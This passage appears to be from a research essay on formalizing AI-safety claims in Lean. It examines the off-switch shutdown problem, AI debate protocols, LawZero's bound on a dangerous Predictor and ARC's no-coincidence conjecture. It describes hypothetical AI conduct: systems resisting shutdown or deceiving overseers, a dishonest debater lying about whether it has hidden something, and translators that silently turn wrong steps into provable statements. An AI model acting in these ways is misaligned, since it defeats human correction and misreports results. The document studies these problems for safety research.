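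Finally, "let us switch it off" can describe several kinds of behavior. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares some definitions. Nate Soares and colleagues wanted agents that tolerate or help with attempts to turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, and tend to repair broken safety measures. Thornley wants agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and are otherwise competent. The paper's own definition applies only in specified circumstances and permits a machine to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. The robot in the off-switch game has no option to deceive the human about its plans, so a proof that it defers does not show that it meets Soares and colleagues' standard.

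*Human Control* (2023) uses another property: the agent never stays on when a vigilant human would have asked it to shut down. It proves this for a preference-learning agent under four conditions, one of which is that the agent knows what the human observes. Garber and colleagues' result instead requires the human to know what the machine observes. A translator who picked the wrong definition of "letting us switch it off" could therefore reverse who must know what the other observes.

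### Honest debaters win

The claim that honest debaters win has a longer history of formal versions, most of them attempts to deal with something the previous version idealized.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the proposal in *AI safety via debate* on the informal claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered whether this is true in a given setting an empirical question. Their formal result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the time needed grows exponentially. They showed that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. Without a debate, such a judge can check only answers that come with a short proof.

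In one of their examples, Alice gives a false count of the primes below 1,024. She must also give the count below 512, so the count for at least one of the two halves must be false. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Bob always wins if he knows the right counts.

For long numbers, however, finding the right counts may take exponential work. The theorem allows for this because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. It also replaces the human judge with an algorithm chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues called these results "analogies only" and did not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

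Experiments with debate then revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, using a number *x* that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that *x* is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and *x* into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor of *x*. Both she and her opponent, Bob, know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but to identify it Bob would have to factor *x*, and no known method does this efficiently.

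The 2018 theorem still holds, since a Bob with unlimited computing power can factor *x*. But if factoring is as hard as it seems, the corresponding statement about debaters with realistic computing power is false. Anyone who took the proof as evidence that honest debaters win was relying on a definition of "debater" that requires unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* changed the requirements so that the honest debater must succeed with a polynomial amount of computation against an opponent with no limit. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find a false step because Alice has not hidden it inside a larger claim. But Alice must be able to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check. Brown-Cohen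 and colleagues say that for a large software change, this would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

The same paper also addresses the worry that human judgment is inconsistent. One of its examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and states that people would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4. In this version, an honest debater accurately reports what people would say, so the theorem's guarantee covers the truth only as far as the raters can recognize it.

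Winning also has a weaker meaning here. The judge accepts a correct claim with probability at least 3/5 and an incorrect one with probability at most 2/5, so a translator who writes "the honest debater always wins" makes a false statement about a single debate. Repetition improves the odds, and the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right at least about 98 percent of the time.

Two papers changed other parts of the set-up. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) was prompted by the amount of human attention that debate requires, and counts how often the judge must consult the debate. It finds that, for any problem debate can decide, this number need only grow logarithmically with the length of the question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols with a single prover and no opposing debater.

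Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, was an attempt to avoid both obfuscation and the need to write everything out. Bob only has to give a probability for each of Alice's subclaims, not find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. Suppose she makes 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob is off by only 0.01, so the obfuscation earns her almost nothing.

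In this protocol, "honest debaters win" makes two claims, that liars do not win and that truth-tellers do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that liars do not win, however they split their claims. The claim about truth-tellers requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. A majority vote among scientific studies is fairly stable. If two-thirds of the studies favor a drug, overturning the majority requires discrediting a quarter of those studies, which gives a sensitivity *ρ* of 4. A long mathematical proof, which one wrong step can ruin, is much less stable, so an honest Alice who relies on one may lose.

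The combined result applies to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it nearly as well as he can. In this equilibrium, Alice answers correctly on more than a fraction 1 − 5*ε* of the questions drawn from a given distribution, which is more than 95 percent when *ε* = 0.01. However, the theorem requires that she can answer every subclaim, and that the argument is stable, on all but a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of the questions, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. With *ε* = 0.01, *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3, each condition may fail on at most about one question in 25,600.

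An average of this kind matters for safety because some questions are more important than others. If 1 percent of them are about whether the AI system has hidden something from its overseers, a debater could lie on all of those and still be within the theorem's 5 percent allowance. This is why the question-by-question guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* matters for safety.

### The choices that recur

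The same few decisions come up in both examples.

| Choice | "Will let us switch it off" | "Honest debaters win" |
|---|---|---|
| Who is idealized | The human never errs, or errs at some rate | The debaters have unlimited computing power, or a realistic amount |
| Worst case or average | Deferring is best for every belief, or for most beliefs that robots will have | Honesty wins on every question, or on most |
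| Asymptotic or finite | The robot defers in the long run, or in one decision | Costs grow slowly as questions get longer, or are affordable for a given system |
| Exact or approximate | Deferring is optimal, or nearly optimal | The debaters play perfectly, or nearly so |
| Which agents and environments | Correctly programmed robots, or faulty ones as well | One distribution of questions, or any |

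If each row offered just two options and they could be combined freely, there would be 2⁵ = 32 formal statements for each claim.

It is easy to overlook the choice between stating that deferring is optimal and stating a limit on how much the robot loses by deferring. If the human in the first example errs 12 percent of the time, deferring is worth 7.8 and acting at once is worth 8. Deferring is then not optimal, but the statement that the robot loses at most 0.5 by it is still true.

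The asymptotic option can also hide large constant factors. In prover-estimator debate, the computation that Bob may need relative to Alice's grows with the number of subclaims *q* as *q* · 2^(3*q*). Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a constant, which is reasonable in an asymptotic theorem, but this factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. Translating "efficient" as "polynomial in the length of the question" gives a provable statement, but doesn't establish whether the debate would be practical to run.

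The order of the quantifiers matters too. The theorem about liars is that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size can respond well. It does not follow that one such Bob can respond well to every Alice. An English sentence such as "an honest opponent can beat any liar" fits both statements, but in Lean the translator must put "for every Alice" and "there is a Bob" in a definite order.

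### Putting a probability on the informal claim

If a claim *I* has several possible readings, one can give each a weight and average over them:

$$P(I) = \sum_i w_i\,P(F_i).$$

Here *wᵢ* is the probability that the speaker meant the reading that *Fᵢ* expresses, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose someone hears the off-switch claim and thinks that the speaker meant the perfect-human reading with probability 0.7 and the any-human reading with probability 0.3. The former is true and the latter false, so

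$$P(I) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

Even a predictor that was certain about both formal statements and had a perfect Brier score on them would still give the informal claim a probability of 0.7. The remaining uncertainty is all about what the speaker meant, so asking the speaker might reduce it, but another proof would not.

A more practical reading is that deferring is best when the actual operators hold the switch. In the example, this is true if their error rate is at most 0.1. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of this, and the readings are weighted 0.4 for the perfect human, 0.2 for any human and 0.4 for the actual operators. Then *P*(*I*) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. If the weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result would be 0.52. A translator who formalized only the perfect-human reading would have reported certainty in both cases. Lean can prove that an error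 rate of at most 0.1 is low enough, but not what the operators' error rate is.

The formula assumes that learning which reading the speaker meant would not change anyone's credence in that reading. This may not hold if the speaker is an expert, because she probably means a version she has reason to believe. *P*(*Fᵢ*) should then be the probability of *Fᵢ* given that she meant it, which may be higher.

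### If the claim is too vague to be true or false

A more basic objection is that the weights may not refer to anything. Someone who says that a machine unsure of our preferences will let us switch it off may never have thought about human error. If so, there is no fact about which error rate they meant, and 0.7 is not the probability of anything. The off-switch claim would then be neither true nor false, so nobody could properly query Bengio and colleagues' Predictor with it.

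One reply is to split the claim into precise versions instead of giving it a single number. A user could be told that deferring is best if the human never errs, that it is not best for every error rate, and that in the example it is best up to an error rate of 0.1. Each version is true or false regardless of what the original speaker meant, and the user can choose the one that fits their decision. For example, someone who knows that the operators err at most 5 percent of the time can work out that deferring is worth at least 8.5 in the example, without needing a credence in the vague sentence.

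This seems right for most practical purposes, and it makes the weights unnecessary unless somebody insists on one number or there is a fact about what the speaker meant. The sharper claims still contain vague words, as Garber and colleagues showed for a human who never errs, but the splitting can stop when all the remaining readings have the same truth value or when the decision does not depend on how they differ.

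Splitting an informal claim into several formal statements covers only the readings that someone has thought of. In 2018, a careful translator could have listed several versions of "honest debaters win", for perfect and imperfect judges and for long and short debates, but might well have missed the one in which both debaters know that an argument is flawed and neither can find the flaw. That version became prominent only after people had tried debate in practice.

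## When the assumptions carry the claim

Many safety theorems have the form "if *A*, then *C*". For example, an honest debater wins if the argument is stable, and a robot should defer if the human never errs. Someone who asks about a scheme usually wants to know whether *C* is true of a real system, which depends on whether *A* is true of it. A predictor can therefore be right to be almost certain of the theorem even though *C* remains doubtful.

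### A bound for conditionals

Let *A* be the claim that a theorem's assumptions hold for a particular system. "If *A*, then *C*" is false only when *A* is true and *C* is false, so that combination has probability 1 − *P*(if *A* then *C*). Subtracting this from *P*(*A*) leaves the probability that *A* and *C* are both true. *C* is at least as probable as that, so

$$P(C) \ge P(A) + P(\text{if } A \text{ then } C) - 1.$$

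Suppose *P*(*A*) is 0.6 and the theorem "if *A*, then *C*" has probability 0.999. Then *P*(*C*) is at least 0.599. It could be as high as 0.999, since *C* may be true even if *A* is false, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Becoming certain of the theorem would raise the lower bound by only 0.001, whereas raising *P*(*A*) to 0.7 would raise it by 0.1.

The bound falls quickly when a theorem has several assumptions. If it has four, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them hold could be as low as 0.6, which again gives a bound of 0.599.

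None of this affects the predictor's score. If the predictor gives the theorem a credence of 0.999 and someone then proves it, the penalty is 0.000001, whatever the probability of *A*. A translator can also make a statement easier to prove by adding assumptions, which tends to improve the predictor's record but makes the statement less useful to the person who asked.

### "No hidden agenda" and Theorem 5.26

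LawZero's safety paper shows how much can depend on *A*. The public announcement, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the main result as a mathematical argument that, under clearly stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The result itself is Theorem 5.26 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues:

$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

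The left side is the probability that the Predictor is dangerous at training step *t*. It is a probability because training involves chance, for example in the network's starting values, so the same procedure could produce many different Predictors.

The technical definition of "dangerous" depends on a harmful event *H* that the designers choose, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimates, would raise the log-odds of *H* by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of an event is the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.) A Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen threshold, compared with withholding every answer.

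To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort the possible Predictors into bands of similar loss, where loss measures disagreement with the Bayesian posterior.

- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training.
- *C*_bad limits how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The proof averages over the bands. Suppose at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at the start, and training multiplies this fraction by at most 1,000. Then at most one in a million is dangerous in each band afterwards, so the overall probability that a Predictor is dangerous is also at most one in a million, however training distributes Predictors among the bands.

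The theorem's main formal assumption, the no-large-enrichment condition, is that some finite *C*_bad exists. This is a weak requirement. Bengio and colleagues also assume that training never produces a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start, which implies that a finite *C*_bad exists if there are finitely many bands. But *C*_bad may be huge, and if it is one billion when *R*_shell is one in a billion, the theorem shows only that a probability is at most 1.

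A predictor should therefore be almost certain of Theorem 5.26. The announcement's phrase "extremely small" also depends on the product of the two factors being small. That claim plays the role of *A*, and someone who gives it probability 0.6 gets a lower bound of about 0.6 for the safety claim.

### Are the two factors small?

The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical conversation turns with each. If 1 percent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

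The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. A single mistaken belief, such as that gradual persuasion is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors, and the fraction could then be as high as 1 percent. Neural networks generalize from one case to similar ones, so their errors on similar conversations are likely to be related. Bengio and colleagues present the number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. They argue more broadly that most ways of being wrong do not fit any particular harmful plan. This seems plausible for plans that need many unrelated errors, but less so for harms that could follow from one general misconception.

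The argument for a small *C*_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no direct signal that favors dangerous Predictors. Training could still favor them by accident if they share some feature that lowers the loss. Bengio and colleagues also state this lack of a signal as a formal symmetry condition on training. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test from a system's behavior and leave its exact relation to the informal idea for future work.

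Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow loss band would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it. Sampling is also difficult in the low-loss bands that matter most, because randomly initialized networks almost never have losses as low as those of trained ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even if both factors are small, several questions remain, including whether the posterior assigns enough probability to the relevant hazards. The theorem measures danger by those probabilities, not by what would actually happen. If the training data contain too little information about some hazard, a Predictor could count as safe and still cause harm.

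The guardrail may also be inadequate over a whole deployment, because it checks answers one at a time and many small increases in risk can add up. Suppose it withholds answers that raise the log-odds of *H* by 0.01 or more, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise them by 0.009. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by 9, which multiplies the odds by about 8,100 and turns a risk of one in a million into about 0.8 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a guarded deployment of the exact posterior stays below the danger threshold.

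The assumptions also exclude misuse, adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The separate argument for accuracy has its own assumptions, including that the Predictor does not confidently misread the statements people ask about.

The term "hidden agenda" also has no direct counterpart in the formal definition of a dangerous Predictor, which concerns the effects of deployment and does not mention goals. A Predictor without any goals could be dangerous because of a systematic error, and one with a hidden goal would not count as dangerous if the guardrail kept its effects small. Bengio and colleagues connect the two by arguing that reliably bringing about an otherwise improbable outcome is the statistical signature of intention. Their argument is reasonable, but a proof of Theorem 5.26 does not establish it.

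The paper is unusually clear about which parts are proved. It uses "Theorem", "Proposition" and "Corollary" only for results that follow deductively from its definitions and requirements, and "Claim", "Argument" and "Assumption" for the rest. The labels show which statements are ready to translate into Lean and which ones a Lean proof would not cover. LawZero also says in the announcement that the case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. But the title omits the conditions, as do some sentences in the body, including one that denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety.

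### The no-coincidence conjecture

A formal statement can also be true for a reason unrelated to the informal claim, and then its truth doesn't support that claim. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research, published a conjecture for which this is a real possibility.

The informal claim comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect to find an explanation. The center wants to explain the behavior of neural networks. A trained network performs far better than a random one, which is also a surprising fact about a mathematical object, so if Gowers is right, it should have an explanation.

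Eric Neyman proposed a formal version in 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates in which each gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Let *K* be such a circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let *Z*(*K*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which receives *K* and an advice string *π*, such that:

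- for every *K* with property *Z*, some *π* of length polynomial in the size of *K* makes *V* accept;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits *K*, no such *π* exists.

Property *Z* plays the part of the outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs that end in *n* zeros, and if the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would have a chance of about 2^(−*n*) of producing an output that ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

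$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For *n* = 10, this is about 10^−445. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns *n* zeros at the end into *n* ones. The idea behind the conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that the advice string can identify this structure.

### How the conjecture could be true for an irrelevant reason

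The conjecture would also follow from NP = coNP, an unproved statement in complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a circuit has property *Z* is a coNP question, because an input ending in *n* zeros whose output also ends in *n* zeros proves a "no".

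If NP and coNP were equal, every "yes" would also have a short certificate. *V* could use that certificate as the advice string and accept exactly the circuits that have property *Z*. It would reject all other circuits, which make up more than 99 percent of random ones. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a proof that the property is this rare. Both parts of the conjecture would therefore be true.

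The original post is consistent with this. It calls the conjecture a much weaker version of NP = coNP and says that changing 99 percent to 100 percent would make the two equivalent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that the 100 percent must refer only to circuits without the property, since *V* has to accept the others. The center's researchers agreed that this wording is more natural.

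A proof of NP = coNP would be a major result, but it would give little support to Gowers' idea. Even if a short certificate counts as a kind of reason, the proof would mean that certificates exist for every true answer to a coNP question, surprising or not, and they would not have to describe any recognizable structure in the circuit. The Alignment Research Center similarly acknowledges that the conjecture is weaker than what it wants, because the advice string might have no natural interpretation as pointing out structure.

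The center's researchers think that NP and coNP are different, so this route is unlikely. But other versions of the conjecture had easier ones.

| Setting | How the formal version can be true |
|---|---|
| Ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input | *V* can run the circuit on a few random inputs and ignore the advice |
| Graphs with far more triangles than expected | The center's researchers found it to be true, but only because the setting was too simple |
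| Reversible circuits made only of Toffoli gates | No circuit has property *Z*, so *V* can reject everything |

A reader raised the last case. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so it leaves a string of zeros unchanged. The post avoids the problem by drawing gates from all reversible functions on three bits. The current version may still have a flaw of this kind, and the Alignment Research Center thinks that version is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

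### What a proof would change

A proof of the conjecture might barely change how much one should believe the idea behind it. The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. In that case, no proof or disproof from those axioms exists, and a predictor's credence in the conjecture would never receive a score.

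So if somebody does find a proof, that is some evidence that the conjecture was true for an unintended reason. Suppose someone starts with these probabilities:

| Possibility | Probability | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| True for the intended reason | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| True for another reason | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| False | 0.5 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, the probability of a proof is 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0475, of which the intended reason accounts for 0.0225. A proof raises the credence in the conjecture from 0.5 to 1, but it raises the credence that the conjecture is true for the intended reason only from 0.45 to about 0.47. Anyone who read the proof could probably see which reason it relied on, but the score would reflect only the outcome of 1.

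People have stated their opinions about the conjecture in words, not numbers. In the LessWrong copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the center says its belief in its research agenda rests at least partly on its belief in the conjecture. One of its researchers, who had discussed the conjecture with several professors, reported that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. One reader considered the general principle almost certainly false because some mathematical truths have only astronomically long proofs. The center replied that a convincing heuristic argument could also count as a reason. Another reader suspected the principle is true but needs extra axioms. The informal notes *refuting NCP* predict that it holds for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general.

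A little evidence also supports the intended reason. The center's researchers generated small random circuits with property *Z* and found that each had an obvious structure that explained the property. This may not hold for large circuits, which are the ones that matter for neural networks.

### Closer to neural networks

Even if the conjecture is true for the intended reason, applying it to AI systems also requires assuming that trained neural networks resemble random reversible circuits in the relevant way. Dunbar and Aaronson think that the conjecture being true would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, while its being false would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models. But they call reversible circuits a toy model and propose replacing them with randomly initialized neural networks. In that version, the rare property would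 be that no input in a given set produces an output whose components are all negative.

For this to be a coincidence, different inputs must give nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson found that suitably scaled wide, deep networks meet this condition exactly when the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The function tanh qualifies, but the widely used ReLU must first be shifted down. Their analysis uses an approximation for wide networks and covers only untrained networks, so it only partly closes the gap.

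*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, another follow-up paper, shows that under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened version of the original conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This result is also conditional, so confidence in the stronger versions depends on that assumption.

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to another formalization, the matching sampling principle, which it presents in *Competing with sampling*. One can estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs. The principle is that every network has a short explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate this average at least as accurately in about the same time. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the principle has led to many concrete technical problems to work on.

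The initial wording allowed the explanation to simply state the average. The Alignment Research Center closed this loophole by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation cannot list the answer for every context.

The principle also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from examples. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of the term. The principle would be easier to write in Lean without this requirement, but random sampling would satisfy the others, so the principle would be true even if no network had an explanation.

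## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

A general error rate is only a starting point for judging a particular translation. Someone who asks about debate has one formal statement *F* and wants to know whether it is faithful to the informal claim *I*. Lean cannot compare the two because *I* is not written in Lean. Researchers have developed indirect checks, some of which rely on a reader to compare *F* with *I*, while others test how *F* relates to other formal statements.

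### Judges and back-translation

The simplest check is to show *I* and *F* to a language model and ask whether they mean the same thing, as Zhang and colleagues did with two models. Human reviewers confirmed 95.7 percent of the acceptances they checked and 80.6 percent of the rejections. These rates imply that the two models caught about 90 percent of the GPT-5.2 agent's unfaithful translations and wrongly rejected about 9 percent of its faithful ones. The check reduced the unfaithful share from roughly 30 percent of all translations to about 4 percent of the accepted ones.

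Across all the systems in the study, the second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 98.7 percent of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. This agreement is weak confirmation, because different language models tend to make similar mistakes.

A judge's rejections also become less informative as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, it rejects 270 of those and 70 faithful ones, so 79 percent of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of those and 99 faithful ones, and the share falls to 8 percent. This may be why so few of GPT-5.2's rejections of newer models' translations turned out to be translation errors. GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations 10 points and 2 points, and nine pairs of differently graded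 statements were proved equivalent in Lean. Acceptances become more reliable as translators improve. In the second case, only 1 of the 892 accepted translations is unfaithful.

Back-translation splits the comparison into two steps. First, a model translates *F* into plain English. It is given only *F*, because if it also had *I* it might repeat the original wording. An independent judge then compares the translation with *I*. Since both texts are in English, a dropped hypothesis or a swapped quantifier should be fairly easy to notice.

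Back-translation is more likely to miss errors that come from Lean's conventions. If *F* contains the inverse of a matrix, the back-translation will probably contain "the inverse of *A*" and match the source, even though Mathlib also defines an inverse for singular matrices. The first model may also translate a slightly wrong statement as the familiar theorem it resembles.

### A second formalization

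Another check is to formalize *I* again, ideally without seeing *F*, and use Lean to try to prove each version from the other. Poiroux and colleagues automated this comparison in BEq+, which applies several proof methods in each direction. One method looks for a match between the two conclusions and then tries to derive one statement's assumptions from the other's. BEq+ reports either "equivalent" or "not established".

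A positive result proves that two statements are equivalent, but a negative one may only mean that the proof methods were too weak. In a test on 3,752 human-labeled pairs of statements, BEq+ recognized only 48.3 percent of the equivalent pairs. Zhang and colleagues used a related tool on 183 pairs of accepted translations. Lean proved 113 pairs equivalent, and the other 70 remained unresolved.

A prover can also be too strong for this purpose. Any two true statements imply each other, so a strong enough prover could show that Pythagoras' theorem is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Poiroux and colleagues therefore restricted how BEq+ uses other theorems from the library, which makes a positive result better evidence that the statements have the same meaning. Someone who only needs the truth value of *I* can drop this restriction, because if the second formalization is faithful, any proof that it is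 equivalent to *F* shows that *F* is true exactly when *I* is.

However, the second formalization may contain the same error as the first. If two translators both assume that the human never errs, they will write equivalent versions of the off-switch claim, and a proof of equivalence will not reveal the assumption. Comparing a translation with a benchmark's reference avoids this problem only if the reference is right, and nearly a third of ProofNet's references were wrong.

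### Test lemmas

A test lemma is a simple fact that should be true if a definition is right. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 test statements and 608 supporting statements about new definitions. Together they make up 36.4 percent of the repository, and about 98 percent of them have proofs.

Such tests are good at exposing mistakes in edge cases. Under the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, nobody could have proved that 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1 is an example. A test that the integers have polynomial growth would have exposed the other faulty definition. Contributors also need to test that a definition excludes what it should, because a definition that everything satisfies would pass every test of what it should include.

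For a claim about debate, someone could prove that a debater who always tells the truth counts as honest and that one who always lies does not. These tests would not determine whether a debater who selects true but misleading evidence is honest, so the person writing them has to decide that. Test lemmas also check only definitions, so they will all still pass if the definition of honesty is right but the translator drops a hypothesis from the theorem.

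### Trying to prove and refute the statement

If people already know whether *I* is true, they can test *F* by trying to prove both *F* and its negation. If they disprove *F* when *I* is true, or prove *F* when *I* is false, the formalization contains an error. If *I* is an open question, an easy proof or disproof of *F* is only a reason to check the formalization more closely.

Programs can do part of this checking. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes tools that search for values that refute a statement and for hypotheses that contradict each other. In an earlier version of one problem in the CombiBench benchmark, a condition meant to pick out the smallest period contradicted a fact that Lean can prove trivially, so any conclusion followed. The tools also flag risky operations, such as a division when Lean cannot show that the denominator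 is never zero.

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used proofs and disproofs in *FaithformBench* to test translators instead of individual translations. They took correct steps of mathematical reasoning and altered them so that most became wrong. Eight systems translated the original and altered steps, and a prover tried to prove and refute the translations. A faithful translator should turn a correct step into a true statement and a wrong step into a false one.

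All four systems fine-tuned for translation often turned wrong steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. In one example, the researchers changed 45 to 51 in an argument about a number *x* with 3^*x* = 5. A translator called Kimina had correctly made *x* a real number in the original, but after the change it made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the statement was vacuously true and therefore provable. The fine-tuned systems that were best at preserving correct steps were also the most likely to correct wrong ones. The four general-purpose models corrected wrong steps much less often.

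Silent correction is a serious problem for alignment claims because it can turn a false claim about safety into a true formal statement, which a predictor could be right to give a high credence. One could test a translator for this by altering alignment results that are already well understood. For example, one could replace the human who never errs in the off-switch theorem with one who errs one time in five, then check whether the translator's formal statement is refutable.

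The method cannot detect a translation that has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. Cornish and colleagues give the extreme case of a translator that would pass every test by outputting 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one.

### Probing consequences

A richer version of this idea is to check what follows from *F*. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) does this with a method called bidirectional provability fingerprinting. A language model reads *I* and writes probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from *I*, or that should or should not imply it. The system translates the probes into Lean, tries for up to 30 seconds to determine how each one relates to *F*, and compares the results with what would be expected from *I*.

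Both directions are necessary because a translation that is too strong still implies everything that *I* implies. To find useful probes, the system also makes altered copies of *I*, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and requests statements that distinguish each copy from the original.

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on 2,183 pairs of informal and Lean statements, using fixed rules to plant errors in some of the Lean versions. They set each method so that it would wrongly flag about 3 percent of the faithful statements.

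| Method | All planted errors detected | Quantifier errors | Hypothesis errors | Type errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 58.9% | 66% | 61% | 40% |
| Language model judge | 63.3% | 74% | 67% | 42% |
| Fingerprinting | 89.6% | 94% | 93% | 66% |

All three methods were weakest on type errors, such as using natural numbers where the source means integers. This is worrying because misunderstandings of how Lean represents types and operations accounted for about a third of the repairs in Formal Conjectures.

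Combining fingerprinting's 89.6 percent detection rate with an error rate gives an estimate of how many errors would remain. If 300 of 1,000 compiling translations are unfaithful, roughly as in Zhang and colleagues' study, fingerprinting would miss about 31 of them and pass 679 of the 700 faithful ones. About 4.4 percent of the translations that pass would then be unfaithful. But the 30 percent error rate comes from an AI agent's own mistakes in textbook mathematics, and the detection rate comes from planted errors in a different dataset. If fingerprinting caught only 60 percent of an agent's real mistakes, 15 percent of the translations that pass would be unfaithful.

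There is some evidence from 384 real translations by an AI system. Fingerprinting agreed with expert labels almost as well as two experts agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, fingerprinting scored 0.77, the two experts 0.81, and a language model judge 0.58. These are the developers' own results in a workshop paper, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. For instance, the categories in its dataset add up to 2,132 pairs instead of 2,183.

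The method also has the same difficulty with true statements that proofs of equivalence have. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. Mohammad and Sheikh consider a faulty version in which, for every point *y* of the set, some point *x* has *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). This is trivial, because *x* can be *y*. A natural probe is whether *f* is bounded above, which follows from the real theorem. But boundedness is a known theorem too, so a prover with access to the library could derive it without using the faulty version, and the probe would fail to distinguish the two versions. This difficulty should matter less for open questions, where the library cannot settle the probes by itself.

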